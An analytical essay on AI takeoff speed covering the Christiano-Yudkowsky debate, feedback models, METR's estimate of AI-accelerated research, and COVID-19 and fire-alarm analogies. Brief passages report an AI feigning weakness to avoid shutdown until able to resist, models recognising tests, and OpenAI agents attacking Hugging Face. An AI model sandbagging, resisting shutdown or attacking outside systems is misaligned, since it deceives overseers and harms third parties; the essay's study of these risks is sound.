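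Christiano proposed asking how long each AI system would need to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability without human help. He and Yudkowsky accepted that a system needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Christiano guessed that the time would roughly halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so his guess implies about 13 years of warning. Yudkowsky expected the answer to stay at "never" until AI passed some critical level, and then to be short. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the conversation, suggested that both men expected a drop from "never" to a finite time, but that Christiano expected the first finite time to be long and Yudkowsky expected it to be short.

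### A model with feedback

One reader complained that Christiano was arguing for continuous change and Yudkowsky for distinct events, as if the two were incompatible. Boiling water, the reader pointed out, shows that steady heating can produce distinct phases. The reader offered a simple model of AI progress with the same property:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and r is the strength of the feedback. If a starts at zero, the solution is

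a = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

and the speed of progress is he^(rt). At first a rises in nearly a straight line, because people do almost all the work. Later it grows exponentially. AI's contribution, ra, equals the human one when e^(rt) = 2, which happens at

t = ln 2 / r

At that moment progress is only twice as fast as at the start. With r = 0.17 per year, for example, progress is 10% faster after about seven months, twice as fast after four years and ten times as fast after 13.5 years. Anyone who measured the speed of research would see the change coming.

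Christiano replied that the model did not undermine his position. He had claimed that when AI takes over from people, it will at first improve at about the pace people had set, because a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. That is true in the model. But he thought later growth would be faster than exponential. He expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year with people doing the work, and about every six months once AI did most of it, with each later doubling quicker than the last. Doublings that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on would all fit into one year. Physical limits would eventually end this acceleration, but even a gradual start could leave little time once AI was doing most of the research.

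### A missing part

Now suppose r is zero until a passes a critical level of 10, and 2 per year from then on. If people add one unit of quality a year, the speed of progress is exactly 1 for ten years. Then it jumps to 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 and doubles every four months after that.

Someone who tracked the speed would have no warning. The quality of AI rises throughout, so someone who knew the critical level could use quality to tell how close the change was, as with the temperature of water. To someone who didn't know that level, the climb from 5 to 9 would look just like the climb from 1 to 5.

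Another reader illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a steam locomotive that lacks one essential part. People can push it at 1 km/h. Once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever travelling at a steady 20 km/h. Christiano's side could answer that real steam engines worked badly for decades before they worked well.

The dispute is therefore about which version of the model describes AI research. General arguments about continuity cannot settle it, because in both versions the quality of AI rises without a jump. Their forecasts are also the same while the feedback is too weak to notice, which helps explain why the two men struggled to agree on a test.

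Yudkowsky often compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change near the threshold makes a large difference. The comparison supports his view on timing, but it is a poor example of a threshold without warning, because Fermi's neutron counts rose steeply before the pile reached it. Scott Alexander doubts the comparison for another reason in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Discoveries aren't lost the way neutrons are, so any AI that can keep improving itself is in a sense already past the threshold. The important question is whether discoveries come faster as the AI gets smarter, or slower as the easy ones run out.

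A third possibility lies between the two versions. Research consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up some of them while people still do the rest. If AI does a share s of the work m times as fast as people, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a computer. Suppose that AI works 1,000 times as fast as people:

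| Share of the work AI can do | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

The last part of AI research to be automated holds back most of the speedup, but some of it is visible earlier. Research is twice as fast when AI can do half the work, though the largest jump comes when AI can do the final 1%. A similar bottleneck has appeared at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that the time people need to review it has become the constraint.

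There would be no warning only if AI jumped from doing almost none of the research to doing all of it. Alexander finds this unlikely. He suggests that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for certain problems, so some level of intelligence must be enough for two-thirds of research. Yudkowsky has to assume that AI first helps a little, then improves for a long time without becoming more helpful, and then becomes superintelligent. Alexander saw no particular evidence for that middle stage.

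Yudkowsky also gave two reasons why useful intermediate systems might have no visible effect. Governments might block their use, as they could with self-driving cars. And an AI that expected people to switch it off might pretend to be less capable until it was strong enough to resist. In either case, a graph of economic growth would stay flat while AI improved. Neither reason would stop a company from using AI in its own research, although the second could make the company's tests unreliable.

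### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. He and Nate Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans can do things that chimpanzees can't, such as travel to the moon.

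They conclude that AI will probably cross a similar threshold, but that nobody knows how far away it is because nobody knows which change in the human brain mattered. AI might need better long-term memory, or the ability to keep learning after training. The threshold might also be the point at which AI can build smarter AI. They think a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that crossing the threshold might take a new design and ten more years. Their wider argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone does not depend on a threshold, but they think the possibility of one is a reason to act before the danger is obvious.

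They also note that models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 within about four years. That is roughly five quadruplings, and none of them set off runaway improvement. This makes it less likely that any given quadrupling will do so, but it is weak evidence about a threshold that depends on an ability the models lack.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring large gains in both. He expected AI companies, which look for such gains on purpose, to find them one at a time. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select people for building nuclear power stations either, but the abilities it did select for, such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, turned out to be general enough for physics. He accepted that the path might look somewhat different when developers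 aim for general ability directly.

The comparison also gives a rough lead time. Animals have been evolving for some 500 million years, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of the history of AI, which he starts in 1955, is about one year. He calls this a very forced comparison and thinks Christiano showed that the example deserves little weight. That seems right, because human evolution happened only once and without developers testing each stage. It is still good evidence that small changes in a brain can have very large effects.

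In a more recent case, Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He thought this was because so few people had been working on the problem. But he agreed that if AI research turned out to be like AlphaZero, self-improvement would be extremely fast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, adds that steady progress inside a company looks instantaneous to the public when its program beats a champion.

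### Growth in phases or along one curve

A similar disagreement exists about economic history. The researcher Ege Erdil, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that the world economy has passed through foraging, farming and industrial phases. Each phase had its own fairly steady growth rate, and the change from one to the next was quick compared with the growth before it. Output doubled about nine times in the foraging phase, seven or eight times in the farming phase and about ten times so far in the industrial phase, so a new phase soon would not be surprising.

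Erdil concludes that people could have foreseen the earlier transitions by less than half the time output then took to double. Output now doubles about every 20 years, which would mean less than ten years of warning. People may also not know what to watch. Erdil notes that in 1400, industry was not growing especially fast compared with the rest of the economy.

Christiano thinks that a single accelerating curve with a lot of noise fits the data better. His main evidence comes from Britain, whose economy grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. Even at 0.6%, an economy doubles in a little over a century, while other farming societies took more than 1,000 years. It is hard to say when Britain switched from one phase to another, if it did.

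Erdil dated the start of the switch to around the English Civil War of the 1640s, when output per person broke away from its earlier trend. He conceded that the break did not appear in total output, that the war might have caused the break, and that a smoother model fit the British figures better than his own.

The smooth curve predicts more acceleration than has occurred. Christiano accepts that British income per person grew only about twice as fast in the 20th century as in the 19th, while such models predict about four times as fast. World growth has also slowed since around 1960. Erdil's forecast rests on two past transitions, one known only from rough guesses about prehistory. The British figures suggest that, with good statistics, the industrial revolution would have been visible for longer than Erdil's rule implies, but nobody had such statistics at the time.

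### Measuring the feedback

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures what AI systems can do by the length of the tasks they complete. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

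The feedback model predicts faster doubling, but more money and computing power could produce it too. A further jump could also go unmeasured. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quoted METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was about as much as METR could measure without new tasks.

Anthropic also describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Reproducing research is easier than doing original research, so this is at best an early instance of AI speeding up AI research.

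In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also said in September that it had not found a sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

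METR then made its own estimate, which it published on 5 November. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interview staff between 12 August and 29 October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used Anthropic's own index of test scores to estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and said that growth in computing power did not explain it.

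If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is compatible with Anthropic's September statement, though the interval also includes a doubling. In the feedback model, AI would then contribute about 70% as much as people do, which is close to the point where the two contribute equally.

This is fairly good evidence for Christiano's version, because a large speed-up has appeared while researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. It counts against the idea that AI would contribute almost nothing to AI research until one missing part was in place. There could still be a second threshold later, when AI no longer needs people. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR thinks the pace could increase further.

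There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. It also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls at the company, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between that figure and 1.9 could exist because they overestimate the help they get, or because bottlenecks elsewhere offset most of it.

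Measures from outside Anthropic show less acceleration. Ramez Naam, a sceptic about runaway progress, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat. Epoch AI's index of the best models has risen at its usual pace since 2024. METR's estimate includes unreleased models from one company, whereas Epoch's index follows the best public models from all companies, so both could be right. But if Anthropic is moving twice as fast, its models should eventually push the index above its trend, unless the company slows down or doesn't release them.

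Outsiders cannot yet check METR's work. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the best available reading of the feedback still comes from one company, which chose to let METR in and decided what the public could see.

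## What the comparison with boiling and COVID-19 can show about AI

Estimates such as METR's mostly interest specialists. In 2026, a much larger audience encountered the idea of a sudden change in AI through comparisons with the early weeks of COVID-19.

### February 2020 as a model for 2026

Matt Shumer, whose company makes an AI writing assistant, published *Something Big Is Happening* on X on 10 February 2026. The post had 76.5 million views about two days later, according to SFist's *AI Insiders Are Sounding Alarms* (2026). It opens with "Think back to February 2020", when most people were ignoring a virus that would close their offices within weeks. Hindustan Times' *New York CEO's chilling warning goes viral* quotes Shumer's view that AI is at the same stage of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

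Shumer used his own job as evidence. He wrote that he could describe a program in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. He expected similar changes in law, finance, medicine and most other office work. On this view, programming is an early part of a general change, as the Wuhan outbreak was an early part of the pandemic.

Friedman (2026), in *It's time to cry wolf over AI*, uses the pandemic to argue that a false alarm is better than a missed danger. He does not claim that AI will follow the curve of an epidemic. His New York Times column of 23 September begins with President Trump's remark in February 2020 that the virus would in theory go away by April. Friedman thinks COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had one thing in common, "a failure of imagination". He says he will stop raising the alarm when the United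 States and China start jointly defending water systems, power grids and the internet. Shumer defends his own essay in a similar way in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, saying that people have a right to know even if there is only a small chance that he is correct.

### The critics

Some readers accepted Shumer's facts but not his conclusions. Om Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, agreed that other professions will change after programming. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, called Shumer's essay a good overview for general readers, but expected people to adapt.

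A New York Times essay, published in Romanian by Antena 3 as *Gândirea apocaliptică* ("apocalyptic thinking"), argues that forecasts of AI progress in programming and mathematics have been strangely accurate, and sometimes too cautious. But it says forecasters have overestimated AI's effects on the rest of the world. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned a decade ago that AI would end radiology as a profession, and the United States now has more radiologists than ever. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 20% within a few years, but it remains very low.

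This criticism concerns the weakest part of Shumer's argument. Wuhan was a good guide to Milan because the virus infected people in both cities in the same way. Programming may be a poor guide to nursing or law, because a computer can test a program immediately, while a legal strategy may take years to test. Shumer expected AI's abilities to arrive before their effects on the economy, so the low unemployment of 2026 doesn't refute him. But the pandemic comparison doesn't show how long that delay should be.

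The essay also points out that COVID-19 did not grow exponentially for long. It could not have done. If 100 infections double every three days, after 90 days they become

100 × 2³⁰ ≈ 107 billion

which is more than ten times the number of people on Earth. Lockdowns and other precautions slowed the spread, and only about a third of Americans had caught the virus when mass vaccination began in December 2020. One can turn this into an argument for warnings, since people took those precautions because they were alarmed. It does mean that a steep curve in February says little about where the curve will end.

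Other critics treat the pandemic as an example of panic. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), the conservative commentator Gary Bauer accepts that AI has dangers but accuses Democrats of using fear of it before an election, as he says they did with COVID-19. Even if someone gains from an alarm, the alarm may still be justified.

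The journalist David Wallace-Wells has disputed the claim that COVID-19 was a panic, though he was not writing about AI. In *The Covid Alarmists Were Closer to the Truth Than Anyone Else*, he notes that people called the government scientist Anthony Fauci hysterical in March 2020 for predicting 100,000 to 200,000 American deaths. The official count is now 1.22 million. The death toll shows that the threat was real, but not whether each lockdown did more good than harm. Readers who think governments overreacted in 2020 and readers who think they acted too late will draw opposite lessons about AI, so the comparison is unlikely to change many minds.

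Friedman's preference for false alarms depends on what they cost. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the event has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when

pL > C

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if p, the probability of that loss, is above 1%. Defending power grids would be useful even if AI never threatened them, so its net cost is small. Slowing AI development could cost much more, and Bauer thinks it would let China take the lead. False alarms also do harm, which Friedman leaves out. In the fable, the boy raises so many that nobody believes him when the wolf does come.

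### Signs without agreement

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people should not expect a moment when everyone agrees it is time to act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can.

He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Each person looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency, and saw people who seemed calm.

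A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It works this way even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky accepts that AI may produce plenty of warning signs, but he claims that people will always be able to dispute what they mean, and that no sign short of AGI itself will work as a fire alarm.

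The events of 2026 mostly support him. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) notes that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that this warning differed mainly in how far it spread. Four days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". On 14 September Trump replied that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

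Commentators also disagreed. That day, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) called for aggressive regulation, while *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) dismissed the fears. The argument continued into late November, when *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguished AI safety from "AI doom".

Some details of Yudkowsky's forecast look less accurate. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep mocking such fears almost until the end. He also expected any general panic to start with a Hollywood film and concern trivial dangers. The alarm of September 2026 started with a resignation and concerned human extinction, and the heads of two leading companies took it seriously. Nobody can yet check his prediction that panic would be unrelated to how close AGI is.

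Companies also acted without waiting for general agreement. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 25 September it had paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. A company can stop its own work even if half the public thinks the danger is imaginary, though its competitors may carry on.

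One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay writes that smoke is as public as a fire alarm, but people obey alarms because they have practised since childhood. If so, a government or company could partly remedy the problem by choosing a somewhat arbitrary trigger in advance and rehearsing its response. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for hacking ability are triggers of this kind, although only the company decides when a model has reached them.

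### The cases side by side

| Case | Is the threshold known? | Can people measure the driver? | Had it happened before? | Precursor | Who could see it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in a pan | Yes, 100 °C at sea level | Yes | Yes, countless times | Driver reading, early instances | Anyone in the kitchen | About a minute from 70 °C |
| Superheated water | No, it varies with the vessel and the air in the water | Yes | Yes | Sometimes "bumping" | Someone who knew the sign | Unpredictable |
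| Mumps in England | Yes, R = 1 | Only indirectly | Yes | Fluctuation signal | Researchers, looking back | About 4 years |
| COVID-19 | Yes, R = 1, but already passed | Roughly, from late January | Similar viruses had spread | Early instances | Readers of public reports | 23 days in Wuhan, 83 in London |
| Chicago pile | Yes, k = 1 | Yes | No | Driver reading | Fermi's team | Days |
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | Yes, enough range to cross without stopping | Yes | No | Hidden progress | Anyone following aviation | Up to 16 years |
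| Induction heads in small networks | Estimated from earlier runs | Yes | Yes, in many runs | Hidden progress | Researchers with access to the network | Median of 975 training steps |
| Test scores of large models | Estimated from weaker models | Yes, by training loss | Yes, on the tests studied | Hidden progress | People able to fine-tune the models | About 6 to 13 months, looking back |
| Runaway AI research | No | Partly | No | Possibly an early instance | Mainly developers and invited evaluators | Unknown |

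The lead times are only roughly comparable because people could have used some of them at the time, while researchers worked out others in hindsight.

People can predict an event that has never happened if they have a good theory and have tested smaller versions, as with the pile. They need little theory if they have seen the event many times, as with boiling water. Runaway AI research is the only case in the table with neither a known threshold nor an earlier example.

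### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no known equivalent of 100 °C or R = 1. Researchers can measure training loss, test scores and the length of tasks that models complete, but nobody has established a level of any of these at which AI would transform the economy or escape human control. Yudkowsky thinks that after each breakthrough people will still not know how many more they need.

A commenter on his essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depended on one rare insight, even someone who knew the exact odds would get no warning. Much of AI progress has been steadier than that, but nobody can use it to predict when AGI will arrive without knowing how much more progress AGI requires.

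AI may also have no single threshold. Lind objects that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence. His argument is about regulation, but it is also a reason to look for separate thresholds. For the comparison to work, researchers would need to proceed as Fermi's team did, by linking a measurement to a particular ability in small systems and then correctly predicting when larger ones will acquire it. This seems feasible for some kinds of hacking, but much harder for a change as vague as "bigger than Covid".

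The lack of repeated trials is just as serious a problem. Yudkowsky remarks that if we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI, we might know that a computer's victory at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have watched only one. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing for human in conversation, and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, yet most people are still not convinced that AGI is imminent. Few of the predictions had a deadline, so these achievements were not necessarily false alarms. If AGI arrived in 2030, the victory at Go in 2016 could count as a warning 14 years in advance.

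Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for repeated trials in earlier fears, such as nuclear war, overpopulation and resource exhaustion, none of which has destroyed civilization. That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of such predictions, but it is biased, because nobody would be left to add one that came true. People also responded to some of the dangers, and the risk of nuclear war has not gone away. Palladium itself says each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning.

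Forecasters could improve by giving every warning a probability and a deadline and publishing the results, including the failures. They could also practise on smaller jumps, since models gain many separate abilities. They would still need many cases, because a signal that raised no false alarms for 20 abilities that did not appear could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

Both sides also choose their examples after the event. Friedman picks two disasters that few people imagined and leaves out those that people expected but that never happened. Shumer picks February 2020 but could have picked the spring of 2003, when SARS was spreading and health authorities were about to stop it. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later. Yudkowsky concedes that many people before Wright said the same and were right.

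The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. For pandemics, one could take every international health emergency declared by the World Health Organization. There were five between 2009 and 2019, and only the first, for swine flu, was a pandemic. For technology, one could collect and score every forecast about flight in a sample of newspapers from the 1890s, along with forecasts about inventions that failed.

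Access to information also differs. Exported cases soon made Wuhan's outbreak visible abroad, but a company can keep an AI model in-house for months. Yudkowsky argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will tend to be surprised. Ball thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

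These views are compatible, because people can have better information and still judge it badly. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. By late 1942, with years of measurements, he could predict which layer would make the pile critical. Outsiders therefore need developers' data more than their opinions. Amodei's offer in September to give independent auditors the same access as employees would help if the auditors choose what to measure and can publish the results on a fixed schedule.

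Finally, AI systems, unlike water, may behave differently when people test them, so evaluators would need measurements that remain reliable even when a system can recognise a test.

### What survives

Boiling and COVID-19 are familiar counterexamples to the common argument that nothing important can be happening because little has changed yet. That argument assumes that effects grow in proportion to their causes, but water at 95 °C looks much like water at 60 °C, and most of London was living normally in early February 2020.

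But showing that normal daily life is very weak evidence against a coming jump doesn't give us a reason to expect one. Suppose daily life would look normal 95% of the time if a jump were coming soon, and 99% of the time if it were not. Seeing normal life then multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so someone who began with a probability of 10% should lower it to about 9.6%.

The comparison cannot show when a jump in AI would happen either. The three weeks in Shumer's opening came from how fast one virus spread and how governments reacted to it, and neither applies to AI. Predicting whether a jump in AI is coming, or when, requires measurements of AI.
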